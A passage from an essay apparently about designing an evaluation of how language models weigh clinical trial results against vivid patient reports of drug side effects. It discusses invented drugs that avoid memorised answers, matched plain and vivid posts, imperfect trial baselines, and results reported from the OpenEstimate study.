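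In other cases, the trial should be a poor match for the question. It might have enrolled only adults when the user asks about children, or recorded only side effects that sent people to hospital. The test should also include questions about whether the drug caused a particular harm, such as one where a single report includes physical proof that it did. A model that answers "the trial found no such cases" would fail those questions.

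The mixture makes it harder for a model to do well by following a fixed rule. A model that always relies on the trial will fail when the trial is small or irrelevant, and one that always relies on patients will fail when R is high. The tester should report results for each kind of case separately, because large errors in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

### Memorised rates, useful details and imperfect trials

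A model may have learned the answer in training. If the test used statins, a model could draw on the published trials and give a good estimate regardless of the posts. Invented drugs avoid this, provided that their names don't resemble those of real ones. Replacing insomnia with a less familiar side effect, such as water tasting of pennies, would also stop a model from relying on what it learned about how common poor sleep is.

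Artificial posts may be tidier than real ones, so a tester would also want some questions about real people. To ask such questions without making the answers easy to recall, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, picked random subgroups from large public datasets, including a US health survey. One such subgroup was adults with diabetes whose blood mercury was within a certain range. Probably no one had published the average weight of that group, but the researchers could calculate it.

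Their results suggest that models are less accurate about such groups than their fluent answers make them seem. Across six models, an estimate was about as informative as data from five randomly chosen members of the group. On the health questions, o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample of five people 74% of the time, but beat a sample of 30 only 38% of the time. Confidence was a weak guide to accuracy for o4-mini and the other models. Another option is to test a model on trials published after its training ended, much as Qin and Andriushchenko did with news events.

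It is hard to make a report more vivid without changing the evidence in it. "I was awake until four every night for three weeks" is more vivid than "I had insomnia," but it also shows that the problem lasted long enough to meet a trial's definition of insomnia, so a model that gives it more weight may be using good judgement. Readers may also reasonably think that a detailed post is less likely to be fake. The tester should therefore write the plain and vivid versions from the same list of facts, have readers check that neither version adds any, and tell the model that every poster took the drug.

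A third version of each post could add a detail that matters, such as a blind test in which the writer correctly identified the weeks when she was taking the drug. The model's estimate of how common insomnia is should hardly change, but its estimate of the probability that the drug caused her insomnia should rise sharply. A model that ignores both this detail and the vivid one has learned to discount stories in general rather than to recognize which details are evidence.

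With real drugs, the tester usually has to treat the rate measured in a trial as the true rate, even though the trial may have missed milder cases. If the drug X trial recorded only half of the insomnia cases, a model that correctly answered 10% would lose points, while one that copied the trial's 5% would get a perfect score. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing trials in which investigators asked every participant about the symptom. Because of chance, the drug X trial also can't show whether 5% or 7% is the better answer, since both are within its 95% interval.
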